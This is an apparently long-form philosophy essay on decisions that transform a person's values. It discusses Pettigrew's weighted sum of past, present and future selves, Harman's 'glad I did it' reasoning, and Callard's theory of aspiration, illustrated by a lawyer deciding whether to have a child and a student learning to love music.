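A better test would compare forecasts of the same event by people who had been through it before and people who had not. Christophe and Hansenne made a similar comparison and found that earlier experience of an event did not explain forecasting errors, but an event such as a grandson's first birthday is not really a new kind of experience. Psychedelic drugs may be more suitable because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have recorded both epistemic and personal transformations after giving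 people these drugs in the laboratory. Researchers could ask newcomers and experienced users beforehand how much they expected to value the session, then ask some months later how much they did value it. If the newcomers predicted their own later answers as well as the experienced users did, it would be hard to maintain that people must have an experience before they can judge its value.

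## Choosing when the choice will change one's values

Even if the lawyer could forecast her later values perfectly, she would still have to decide whether her present or later values should settle the matter. Suppose that at 30 she prefers a life without children. If she becomes a mother, she will prefer the life with her child, and if she stays childless, she will grow slightly fonder of the life she has. Knowing what motherhood is like would not remove this difficulty, because the difficulty comes from personal transformation, a change in a person's core preferences, values or outlook.

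### Big decisions and the young Russian

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the difficulty in 2006, eight years before Paul's book. She wrote about "big decisions", which are hard to undo and change the beliefs and desires a person reasons from. The *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020) gives the example of Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. Ullmann-Margalit argued that because standard decision theory relies on a person's preferences, it has no stable standard to apply if the choice will replace them. She thought people could still choose reasonably by making such changes more gradual and easier to reverse, as a couple does by living together before marrying.

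In 1984 Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will one day inherit large estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages. So he signs a document that will give them the land and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing, but in middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

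Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife should refuse anyway, because the older man is not, in an ethically important sense, the person she made the promise to.

Treating a later self as someone else has awkward consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rebecca Chan applies a similar thought to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an unbeliever should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If faith would turn the unbeliever into somebody else, that other person would get the reward. By the same reasoning, the lawyer would gain nothing from being a happy mother. The older Russian could also ask why a man who no longer exists should decide what happens to his land.

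### A weighted sum of selves

Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes some philosophers' view that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons. On this view, the lawyer should stay childless unless she now cares about satisfying her later desires. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a way to take a person's other selves into account as well. He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that adopting one might change his values.

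Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose members are her selves at different times. The present self is the chief executive, who makes the decision on behalf of all of them. Each option gets the score

V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃.

U₁, U₂ and U₃ are utilities, which measure how strongly her past, present and future selves each value the life that the option leads to. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each self counts, and they add up to 1. If an option could lead to several lives, its score is the expected value of V, based on the probabilities she now gives to those lives. She should choose the option with the highest score.

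Suppose that at 30 the lawyer rates parenthood 3 and childlessness 6. If she has a child, her later self will rate parenthood 9. If she does not, her later self will rate childlessness 7. Leave her past selves out for the moment, and let w be the weight of her present self, so that her later self has a weight of 1 − w. The scores are

parenthood: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

childlessness: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w.

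Parenthood wins when 9 − 6w is greater than 7 − w, which is when w is below 0.4.

| Weight of the present self | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

The four ratings are the same in every row. The lawyer could be right about all of them and still not know whether to have a child, because they don't determine w.

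Giving each self equal weight does not settle the choice either, because the result depends on how many later selves she counts. With one present self and one later self, childlessness scores 6.5 and parenthood 6. If she counts herself at 40, 50 and 60 as three later selves with the same ratings, her present self's share falls to a quarter, and parenthood scores higher, with 7.5 against 6.75. She cannot work out from her forecasts how many selves to count. Pettigrew also denies that rationality requires equal weights, since they could alienate a person from her own decisions.

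A person's past values can also affect what they should choose. Many philosophers think past values should carry no weight, and Richard Brandt found it strange that anyone should decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew responds with the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and also to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to take up a university place in physics that she owes to that studying. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the selves who made those sacrifices, much as a woman might consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who had worked hard for her education.

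Suppose the lawyer at 20 rated parenthood 8 and childlessness 4. If that self has a weight of 0.2 and the other two selves have 0.4 each, parenthood scores 6.4 and childlessness 6.0.

### What could set the weights

Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that restrict the weights, but he discusses considerations a person might use to set them. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. Two selves may be connected because one benefits from the other's sacrifices, because they share memories and beliefs, or because they value similar things.

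Giving less weight to later selves whose values are further from one's present values counts against choices that would change those values a lot. If the lawyer stays childless, she will later value much the same things as she does now, but if she becomes a mother, she will not. If she gives either later self a weight of 0.7, parenthood scores 7.2 and staying childless scores 6.7. If she lowers only the mother's weight, to 0.55, parenthood scores 6.3 and staying childless comes out ahead.

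Pettigrew wants a discount like this because the sum can otherwise favor abandoning one's values. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either work for small reforms or train herself to approve of the oppression. Her past and present selves rate life under the oppression 2, and all her selves would rate life after the reforms 3. If she trains herself to approve, her later self will rate life under the oppression 8. With equal weights for past, present and future selves, approval scores (2 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 4, and reform scores 3. Pettigrew finds this kind of conclusion monstrous. Giving no weight to morally impermissible values would block it, but he points out that this would not cover milder cases, such as people we accuse of selling out.

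The problem with giving closer selves more weight is that it favours whichever self is choosing. The young Russian and the landowner he will become have the same reason to discount each other.

Closeness also favours present values, whether or not they are good. Pettigrew's character Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that he will no longer want to when he retires. Closeness supports binding himself because it favours his present self, and this seems right. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the case. Fernanda would now like to spend the money on quirky portraits, but she knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. Closeness supports the portraits, but Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because that self's values are morally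 better.

Pettigrew's sum permits this but does not require it. The example also raises a doubt about the Russian's case. People may want his wife to keep her promise because they approve of his generosity, and they might feel differently about a young miser who had made his wife promise never to let him give anything away.

It may also matter whether a person welcomes the change. The Russian dreads losing his ideals, while the lawyer hopes to care less about her career. Her hope is partly a preference about which values to have, like that of Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, who values seriousness but wishes he valued it slightly less. She could take the hope as a reason to trust her later self more than the Russian trusts his. Pettigrew would let such a preference count, but would not let it overrule everything else she values. The hope also supports only the change she has in mind,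 so it gives her no reason to defer to a later self who has become more anxious about money.

### Comparing one self's ratings with another's

Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as third parties. The lawyer wants to know whether to become this mother, and adding in the mother's wishes as if they were a colleague's does not help her see them as her own. Pettigrew accepts the comparison with a group and thinks ordinary speech supports it, since people who have changed a great deal often say they used to be a different person.

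The comparison fails in one respect: the members of a company usually exist whatever the chief executive decides, but only one of the lawyer's two later selves will ever exist, and her decision determines which. A fair way of dividing influence among existing people may not suit a choice between possible people.

Paul also doubts that a person can meaningfully compare how strongly her different selves value things. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. The lawyer's answer depends on this kind of comparison. If the mother's rating of parenthood should be 7.5 rather than 9, parenthood rates higher overall only if the present self's weight is below about 0.14. If it should be 7 or less, parenthood cannot rate higher, whatever the weight.

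Pettigrew compares combining the values of a person's different selves to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. To put two selves on a common scale, one has to match both the zero and the unit. Setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would do this, but then someone could raise the value of a lemon ice cream on that scale just by imagining worse tortures.

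One could also look for two outcomes that both selves value equally. Pettigrew argues that such outcomes are hard to find, because a full description of an outcome includes everything the person cares about. The lawyer may like chocolate just as much after she has a child, but she will rate a childless life with chocolate differently.

His own solution is to compare gaps. At 30 the lawyer rated childlessness 6 and parenthood 3, a gap of 3 points. Suppose that as a mother she judges that parenthood has risen in value for her by twice that gap, and that childlessness has fallen by the original 3 points. Her new ratings are then 3 + 6 = 9 for parenthood and 6 − 3 = 3 for childlessness. These two ratings are enough to fix both the zero and the unit.

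People may well be able to make such judgements, but in this case only the mother can. The lawyer has to decide at 30, so she would have to rely on parents' memories of what they used to want, and people do not always remember their earlier values accurately.

Even with a common scale, the total can depend on how finely she describes the outcomes, such as whether she treats "having a child" as one outcome or distinguishes a shy child from an outgoing one. Pettigrew proposes describing them in enough detail to cover everything that any of her selves would ever care about, which is a lot to ask of someone still deciding which of those selves to become.

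According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher R. A. Briggs instead gives priority to a person's actual preferences over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, without favouring her present preferences over her future ones. This explains why the lawyer, once she is a mother, need not care what she would have wanted as a childless woman of 40.

It is less clear how the rule helps her decide beforehand, because her choice determines which later preferences become actual. Suppose she applies it by averaging the ratings of her actual selves, and that as a mother she would rate childlessness 3. If she has the child, her actual selves rate parenthood 6 on average and childlessness 4.5, so the rule supports her choice. If she stays childless, both of her actual selves prefer childlessness, so the rule supports that choice too.

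### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle such questions more simply, by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a case in which this works. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work.

A 14-year-old considering having a baby could reason in the same way. She knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl is right about this but should wait anyway.

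On Harman's account, the mother's later gladness is reasonable. She may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still prefer that her child exists, because she loves him. At 14 she has no child to love, so she does not yet have that reason for the preference. A person can therefore know that she will later have a reasonable preference, one not based on misleading evidence, and still have no reason to adopt it now.

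Beliefs may differ from preferences in this respect. If someone knows that tomorrow, with better evidence, she will believe that the bridge is unsafe, she has a good reason to believe it today, because both beliefs are judged by the same fact. Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed standard, since which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom a person loves, and that changes over time.

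Harman would be glad to have worked on the paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is a sign that she should work. But the girl would be glad of her child whether or not having him so young was a good idea, so her gladness is little help in judging whether it is.

If the lawyer has a child, she will be glad she did, and if she stays childless, she will probably be glad of that. But the option she would be gladder about is not always the one she should choose, as an example from Harman shows. Mary, a mother of four, is only just coping, and a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she did not, she would be only mildly satisfied at having been sensible. She should not have the child, even though she would be gladder if she did.

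Mary's case also raises a difficulty for the weighted sum. The lawyer's rating of 9 as a mother may come largely from her love for a particular child, and that love counts in the sum like any other source of value. If Mary gave her later self enough weight, the sum could favor having the fifth child.

Harman also considers a simpler diagnosis, that nobody can justify a choice by a fact that depends on making it. She doubts that this covers every case. Some experiences might give a person a reasonable aversion to something she was right to do. That person might regret acting if she acted and be glad she had refrained if she refrained. Her preference would then not depend on her choice, but it would still be a bad guide. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist.

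Pettigrew rejects the reasoning more completely, even for everyday choices, because he thinks it makes the wrong comparison. It uses the mother's ratings of both parenthood and childlessness, whereas he compares the mother's rating of parenthood with the childless woman's rating of childlessness.

He illustrates the difference with a diner choosing between two menus. One begins with a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The other begins with a pill that makes her hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate ice cream. On the first menu she will wish she were eating chocolate, and on the second she will be glad she is not eating sorbet. The first menu is still obviously better, because she eats something she loves.

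Harman (2015) agrees with the philosophers who think that testimony can make the choice rational, but *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. The lawyer might therefore learn more by asking parents how they spend their evenings and what they gave up than by asking whether they are glad.

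### Learning and accommodation

People also come to approve of their lives by making the best of them. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. The standard example is sour grapes, in which a person comes to think the worse option is better because she cannot escape it. If the firm turned the lawyer down for partnership because she worked part-time, she might decide that partnership was never worth having.

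Such a preference need not be irrational. The *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* gives the example of someone who suddenly becomes poor and develops new preferences that suit her situation. It may be rational for her to have them, even though it would have been better if she had never become poor.

Howard (2015) discusses an extreme case of later approval in *Transforming Others*. An old clown from the Fratellini family told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the son's approval obviously does not justify what the father did. In her view, people's later attitudes can help justify a decision made for them only if we compare their attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. If the father had left his legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too.

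Howard applies the same standard to parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. Harman also uses this case, and assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing. Howard rejects that assumption, but agrees that parents cannot justify refusing the implant just by predicting that they will be glad they refused. She adds that they cannot justify choosing the implant that way either.

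Governments face a version of the problem when they steer people towards a choice and then ask whether those people approve. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, notes that people may approve afterwards only because the choice changed their values.

The judgement of the lawyer's later self would deserve some deference now if she had learned something, just as a better-informed belief does, but much less if she had only grown used to her situation. Harman excludes some cases of apparent learning, such as when a drug makes a person happy with terrible decisions, or when misleading evidence from an expedition convinces her that it was worth the expense.

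In less obvious cases, one could ask what the person has found out and whether it would still be true if she were free to leave. A mother might discover that she enjoys explaining things to a four-year-old, something she had never tried before. This would be just as true if she had discovered it as an aunt. If someone decides that partnership is worthless the week after the firm turns her down, her new view looks more like consolation.

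Another test is to imagine that the lost option came back. If the firm offered her the partnership again and she wanted it at once, she had probably only been consoling herself. But this test can miss deeper accommodation. The old clown might well refuse an operation to correct his walk, because he had built his whole life around it.

Love for a particular child fits neither description well. The mother has not talked herself into liking a worse life just because she cannot leave it, and she could not have learned about the child at 30, because he did not exist. But she may also learn things from bringing him up, such as that winning in court had mattered less to her than she thought, and the lawyer at 30 would have had some reason to listen to that. Her love for him and what she learned would both raise her rating of parenthood, and even she might find it hard to say how much of the 9 came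 from each.

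## Aspiration as the attempt to acquire a value

The lawyer can do more than forecast how her values might change and weigh those changes. She hopes to become a patient parent, and she could start working on that now, for instance by looking after a friend's children on Saturdays. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that working to acquire a value in this way can be rational, even for someone who so far only partly grasps it.

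### The music student

Callard explains the puzzle in an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018). A student who does not much care for classical music signs up for a class in order to appreciate it. If she gives the value of music as her reason, she is citing a value she does not really see yet, which is why she needs the class. If she cites something she already cares about, such as her grades, she explains why she wants a grade but not why she wants to love music. It seems that nobody could have a reason to acquire an interest they do not already have.

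The class looks like a mistake by the standards of decision theory. Hartman (2019) writes in his review *Aspiration* that another psychology course would satisfy the student's current desires much better. Callard thinks that when people taking up new pursuits regularly fail to meet a standard of rationality, we should consider whether it is the right standard for what they are doing, so she does not conclude that the student is irrational.

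Callard compares two students, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without learning to understand music at all. Jane would reject any method that earned her the grade but brought her no closer to appreciating music.

Jane's efforts began before she enrolled. In Hartman's account, she had already glimpsed the value of music and was discontented with how little she cared about it. Callard (2018) accepts in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book, that a person's first interest often comes from outside, such as from a concert, or from a stay in Osaka for someone who goes on to love fine food. But such an accident cannot explain the years of work that follow.

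During the term, Jane does things that a music lover would not need to do. She promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and imagines herself walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates music. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't go to a film instead, and once there she pinches herself to stay awake. If this works, she will gradually be able to stop using these tricks. Years later she may have season tickets, notice how two performances of a piece differ, and mind having to miss a concert. She may then say that this was what she had wanted all along, though she could not have described it when she enrolled.

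### A reason with two faces

Callard calls Jane's reason for taking the class a proleptic reason, a term she had introduced in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). It is a provisional reason that stands in for a fuller one Jane hopes to grasp later. Callard says it has two faces. The proximate face is what appeals to Jane now, such as the grade, the admirable people in the class, or a fantasy of a richer life. The distal face is the value of music as Jane will see it if she succeeds. Jane can already name that value, but Callard says in the interview that Jane's words will sound "a little bit hollow" because she cannot say much more.

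Callard argues that Jane's two considerations combine into one reason, which suits someone who is partway between two conditions. Jane does not have two separate reasons, like someone who walks to the shop for milk and for the exercise. If she had a music lover's reason and also wanted a grade, she would be a music lover who was oddly taking a beginners' class. If she had only the wish for a grade, she would be in the same position as Brad.

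Jane also knows that her appreciation falls short. Callard gives the example of Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is satisfied with that, while Anne wants to appreciate music more, and Callard holds that only Anne has a reason to take the class. In Callard's view, a desire to listen to music can explain why someone listens, but not why she tries to strengthen that desire.

Because Jane doubts her own grasp, she needs other people in a way that a patient does not. A patient may know nothing about medicine, but he knows that he wants to be cured and can leave the rest to his doctor. Jane cannot even be sure that she wants to become a music lover, and her teacher cannot appreciate music for her. She relies on him to tell her whether she is listening well, though less as she improves.

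Callard probably overstates this dependence. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, mentions Paul Pena, a blind blues musician who came across the music of Tuva, in central Asia, and taught himself its throat singing and language. Pena still had Tuvan singers to imitate. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's aspirants have such models, and that she does not seem to consider anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values. Such a person would have no one to tell her whether she was making progress.

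Watching one's own progress also has a drawback, which Callard accepts. A would-be music lover has to divide her attention between the music and checking whether she is paying attention. Someone trying to become kind may hurt a friend and worry mostly about what this means for her efforts at kindness. The lawyer might spend a toddler's tantrum wondering how patient she was being. Wolfson thinks people don't watch themselves this way in many cases that Callard counts as aspiration, such as making a friend, where they are usually interested in each other and not in their own development.

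### Ambition, drift, decision and self-cultivation

Ambition, in Callard's sense, is the pursuit of large goals that serve values a person already has. It can be hard to distinguish from aspiration. Suppose a third student, Oliver, takes the music class only to seem cultured. He seeks the teacher's approval as eagerly as Jane does and falls asleep during the same symphonies. Wolfson describes a similar character, a social climber who studies wine, and points out that he too has to submit to other people's judgement, if only to find out whether his bluffing works. Jane may also hope that knowing about music will make people like her more, so listing their motives might not distinguish her from Oliver either.

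Oliver and Jane differ in what they would accept as a substitute. If someone gave Oliver twenty remarks to memorise that would fool any dinner guest, he could stop going to concerts. The remarks would not give Jane what she mainly wants. But if Oliver starts staying for the second half when nobody he knows is there, he may have begun to aspire.

This test is better for explaining the difference than for detecting it. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, agrees with Callard that trying to like something differs from pretending to like it, but imagines taking a yoga class and being unable to tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Her friends might be equally unsure. People are also under pressure to have certain aspirations, such as to be the sort of person who wants kale and not doughnuts. Callard herself says that when we aspire, we pretend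 to enjoy the work, "even to ourselves". So Jane could sincerely but wrongly say that she would refuse Oliver's twenty remarks.

People can also acquire a value without trying to. Thomason describes someone who gets up early to exercise because she has no other time for it. She starts waking early on other days too, finds she gets more done, and is called a morning person by a colleague. She now sees what is good about early mornings, but she never set out to learn this. Callard would not call this aspiration, since she says in the interview that people cannot aspire to something unknowingly. Yet she also writes, in a passage Thomason quotes, that people often find they have been aspiring for some time without having decided to.

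The two statements are compatible if a person can know what she is trying to do without having decided to do it. A wife who keeps holding back spiteful remarks knows that she is trying to be more loving, whereas the early riser was only trying to fit in some exercise. Thomason worries that the more conscious effort Callard's account requires, the fewer cases it covers, and that academics, who tend to reflect on their choices, may overestimate how common such effort is. The Dutch and German panels do not settle this, because they measured what people valued, not whether they had tried to value it.

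Aspiration also differs from making one decision and letting the change happen. According to *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard opposes Paul and Ullmann-Margalit's idea that deliberation ends in "a simple decision to be changed". Someone who takes a drug to reduce his craving for cigarettes makes such a decision.

A harder case would be a pill that made Jane love Bach by morning and let her hear everything an experienced listener hears. She would then have the value she wanted, and it is difficult to say what her appreciation would lack, but she would have had no part in bringing it about. This matters to Callard because, as Hartman reports, she thinks a person deserves praise for a feature of herself only to the extent that aspiration helps to explain it. It would matter much less to someone who only wanted to know what Jane will value next year.

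Finally, people can change themselves to serve values they already hold, which Callard calls self-cultivation. On her podcast Minds Almost Meeting, her example is wanting to enjoy exercise because it is good for one's health. In her chapter, she discusses an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so although he had to resist his parents' expectations, he did not have to learn to value clowning.

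Katsafanas's own experience of running is harder to classify. He hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He tried to make himself enjoy the running itself, and eventually he loved it. If he wanted to enjoy it only so that he would get out more, this was self-cultivation, although it left him with a new value. If he suspected that running had something good in it that he had so far missed, it was aspiration. He may well have had both thoughts.

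Hartman objects to how much Callard makes depend on this distinction. Suppose someone who already values honesty follows a plan to become more honest, and succeeds. Under Callard's rule, she gets no credit for the result because she was cultivating a value she already had. Hartman finds this very counterintuitive.

The lawyer's hope could be a case of self-cultivation or aspiration. She is cultivating herself if she wants to be patient because she already cares about children's welfare, and aspiring if she suspects that an afternoon with a small child has some value she cannot yet see. She might express her hope in the same words in both cases, so anyone trying to tell which it is would have to ask what she thinks she is missing.

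### Why the later self sets the standard

Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose Jane comes to value music. If her new value follows from values she already had, for example because she values relaxation and finds that music relaxes her, then she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it does not, it seems to have come about by accident or through outside influence, and she did not bring it about herself. Either way, she has not created a new value in herself.

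In Callard's view, the dilemma arises only if the earlier self has to set the standard for the later one. The philosopher Joseph Raz described people's commitments this way, comparing them to promises. A father who unwisely promises his son fireworks, for example, may then have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why the father made the promise. If he had a reason, we still have to explain where the reason came from, and if he had none, the promise was arbitrary.

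She therefore reverses the relation between the earlier and later selves. Jane tries to live up to the music lover she hopes to become, rather than binding her later self to anything. What she does in the class counts as going well or badly depending on how far it leads towards that person's appreciation of music. The change is not an accident, because the two selves are connected, but the later value is still new, since it does not derive from her earlier ones.

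Jane's present curiosity, her teacher and her chocolate cause her efforts, so this does not require the future to cause the past. Her later appreciation is only the standard for those efforts, much as an adult's pronunciation of a word is the standard for a child's first attempts at it.

Alternatively, the value of music itself might guide Jane, since it already exists. Callard replies that pinching oneself to stay awake is normally a sign of not appreciating music. It makes sense as a response to music only as a step towards listening without pinching. So we have to mention the later listening to understand what Jane is doing. It is less clear that her future self has to be the standard. If Jane drops out in the third week, the later music lover will never exist, but we can still ask whether going to the symphony was a good way to learn. We might answer by describing the listener she would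 have become, or just by describing what there is to hear. Callard thinks the choice between these descriptions matters little, because she understands the self in terms of what it values.

With this reversal, Callard also answers the view that transformation is a leap. If, as Paul argues, nobody can know the value of a wholly new kind of experience beforehand, choosing to have a child seems, in Thomason's comparison, like walking off a cliff. Callard replies that people usually approach parenthood gradually. They fantasise about it, read about it and watch other people's children while thinking about having their own. A couple says "let's go for it" in the middle of this process. By then each of them has been trying to see things as a parent does, perhaps for years, and has had many chances to correct a mistaken idea of parenthood.

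The answer works better for music than for children. Wolfson points out that a student can drop a class and a babysitter can go home, but a parent who finds that parenthood does not suit her is still a parent. He adds that many people say their first sight of their newborn transformed them instantly, which is hard to describe as the result of rational effort. The lawyer's Saturdays with her friend's children could make the leap into parenthood smaller but would not eliminate it.

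Aspiring can also mean giving something up. Callard notes that people who call themselves child-free by choice value their freedom to devote themselves to work, travel or friends, and do not see themselves as merely lacking children. They would have to become less attached to that freedom to become parents in outlook as well as in fact. Callard says they would be exchanging known goods for something that "may or may not be good". The later self's standard does not help with that decision. Jane can use it to judge how well she is learning to love music, but she needs another reason to think that loving music is worth a year of her evenings.

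### Whether Jane needs a new kind of reason

Katsafanas agrees that people work to acquire values, but he doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. Running was gruelling when he started, but the fresh air and the challenge gave him enough reason to do it. As he grew fitter, it became almost effortless, and he began to enjoy things he had not noticed before, such as holding himself to a course despite pain. He had sufficient reason to run at every stage, and he gained more reasons over time. He thinks the same could be true of Jane.

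In her chapter, Callard considers an explanation of this type, in which Jane sat through an opera because she had promised herself a chocolate bar, and each of her other actions had a similar separate motive. Callard objects that the change in Jane's values would then be a by-product of many small actions, even though she was trying to achieve it. This is a good objection to an account that mentions only motives like chocolate, but it is weaker against Katsafanas, who was trying to love running and can count that wish among his ordinary desires. The disagreement is then about what could justify the wish.

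He also denies that a reason with two inseparable parts is anything special. A skilled athlete wants to win, but against opponents who might beat him. If he only wanted difficulty, he could put rocks in his socks, and if he only wanted to win, he could play against children. The two wishes combine into a wish for strong but beatable opponents, and nobody thinks this requires a new theory of reasons. Callard could reply that the athlete understands what he wants, while Jane thinks her understanding is inadequate.

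But Katsafanas thinks inadequate understanding is ordinary too. A man arguing with a friend knows that they are arguing about who is at fault, but he may not know that jealousy is making him so fierce, and he still acts intentionally. Similarly, Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that she cannot yet explain why, and that people she respects love it. Callard would point out that Jane listens in order to discover what is good about music, whereas the man is not arguing in order to discover his jealousy. However, wanting to discover something is a reason that Jane already has and understands.

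Wolfson builds his account on such reasons. He imagines a student who has heard a piece that moved or intrigued her, and has then read a critic who evidently heard more in it than she did. She takes the class because she is interested. When her enthusiasm fades, she reminds herself of what drew her in, or concludes that she isn't so interested after all and leaves. She understands her own motives throughout. Wolfson adds that people falling in love also have a lot to learn about each other, and they don't have to force themselves to ignore boredom.

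Callard's student does have to, and Wolfson suspects this is because she has no real interest in music. She believes music is good, but she gets little pleasure from it and feels guilty about that. In that case she acts from dissatisfaction with herself, which is also an ordinary motive and can be a strong one. Wolfson explains Anne and Sue the same way. Anne takes the class because, unlike Sue, she is dissatisfied with how much she appreciates music.

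Wolfson argues that Callard keeps treating a partial grasp of a value as if it were no grasp at all, so that the later self has to supply all of the understanding. This is a little unfair, since Callard writes that people partly appreciate many of the values they do not fully appreciate, and that an "inkling" can be enough to act on. But she also says that the aspirant's ignorance runs "all the way down", which is hard to reconcile with partial appreciation.

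The dispute bears on internalism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons must be ones she could reach by reasoning from her current desires. Callard argues in her 2016 paper that proleptic reasons don't fit this view, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. But if Jane's curiosity or dissatisfaction is enough to justify taking the class, her case is not a counterexample to internalism.

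The critics have the better case about why Jane goes to the class. They explain it with motives that everyone already accepts, and Callard has not shown that those motives are too weak. She is more convincing about how to judge what Jane does there. Curiosity about music does not determine what would count as hearing it well, and Jane expects her own idea of hearing it well to improve.

### Aspirations that fail, or aim at something worthless

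An aspirant can pursue a good end in a disastrous way. In Elena Ferrante's *My Brilliant Friend* series, Lila marries Stefano partly to take control of her own life, and he soon beats and rapes her. Callard says in the interview that marrying him was both aspiration and a mistake. She expects aspirants to go wrong often because they do not fully know what they are doing and they learn by imitating others.

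Aspirants can also fail to change. Callard's main example is Alcibiades, the politician in Plato's *Symposium*, who feels ashamed of pursuing honour whenever he listens to Socrates but goes back to it as soon as he leaves. Callard thinks he did not try hard enough. Wolfson thinks he was ashamed of his own life but never wanted to live as a philosopher.

Jane would have trouble making the same diagnosis of herself. If she is bored in the sixth week, she may be learning slowly, or she may have a limited capacity to enjoy music. Callard accepts that at some point it becomes appropriate for someone else to tell an aspirant to try harder or to give up. She does not say how that person could know which to advise, and a teacher who has spent his life in music may be reluctant to tell a student to give up.

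Callard concluded that we call someone an aspirant only if we think that what they are moving towards is good. She began her book believing that people could aspire to anything they could value, including bad things. But when she tried to describe someone aspiring to become a gangster, she found that every version of the story could equally well be about an ambitious man who already wanted money and power.

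Thomason finds this too moralistic. In 1975 Lemmy Kilmister, the singer of Motörhead, said his band would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. One can imagine the band turning up their amplifiers, learning to play faster and making their songs raunchier for something most people would struggle to recognise as good. Wolfson makes a related point about the mafia's code of silence, which could count as a value in the sense that people organise their lives around it. If a value is whatever a person treats as important over time and as a reason for acting, someone can work to acquire a bad one.

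However we use the word "aspiration", a person starting out cannot tell whether there is anything of value to appreciate. Imagine a man who joins a sect whose elders tell him that its teaching will make sense only after years of study. He feels that his understanding is defective, relies on his teachers and makes himself stay awake through the sermons. Ten years later he is sure that it was worthwhile. Callard can say that he was never really aspiring, because there was nothing there to appreciate. But he could not have known this at the start, and his later approval does not show that she is wrong.

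His position differs from Jane's in ways that an outsider could check. Jane can compare her teacher's opinion with those of other musicians, and she can leave without losing everyone she knows. She also starts to hear things that she can point out to a friend who has not taken the class. This doesn't prove that music is worth her time, but it makes it less likely that her teacher has merely talked her into thinking so.

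### What an aspirant can truthfully say

If Jane says when she enrols that she is taking the class because music is one of the great goods of civilisation, she overstates her love of music. If she says she is taking it for the grade, she gives Brad's reason rather than her own. She could truthfully say that she mostly misses something in this music, that she once caught a little of it, and that a good grade alone would not satisfy her. She could also name the people whose way of listening she wants to learn.

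All of that is about the present, and she is in a fairly good position to know it, allowing for Thomason's doubts about self-deception. If she adds that she will love music in five years, she is making a forecast, and is as open to error as anyone else who predicts how they will change. She has even less basis for predicting what exactly she will love about it because, according to Callard, much of what an experienced listener values is the pleasure of hearing fine differences, which Jane cannot hear yet.

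Her idea of her goal will also change as she learns. Callard says that most people who act for a purpose are guided by a sense of where they are going, but that an aspirant's sense of where she is going is itself "going somewhere". Jane may enrol with symphonies in mind and find, two years later, that she cares most about lute songs, which she had never heard of when she enrolled. Her statement at enrolment would still have been true, since it gave the direction in which she was working, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a prediction of what she would come to value most.

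The lawyer's hope to be a patient parent who cares less about her career may be similar. She can say what dissatisfies her, perhaps that she answers emails while her friend's son talks to her, and she can name a mother or a teacher whose attention to children she admires. At 30 she may not be able to say what patience will mean to her once she has more of it, or whether she will want a child of her own to be patient with.

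## How well stated hopes predict later goals and satisfaction

Researchers can compare a person's hope with their later life even if the person was only describing a direction. Suppose the lawyer writes at 30 that she hopes to become a patient parent who cares less about her career. Ten years later, researchers could ask whether she still hopes for this, whether it has happened and, if so, whether she is glad. She might want a child as much as ever but have been unable to have one, or she might be a patient mother who misses the courtroom.

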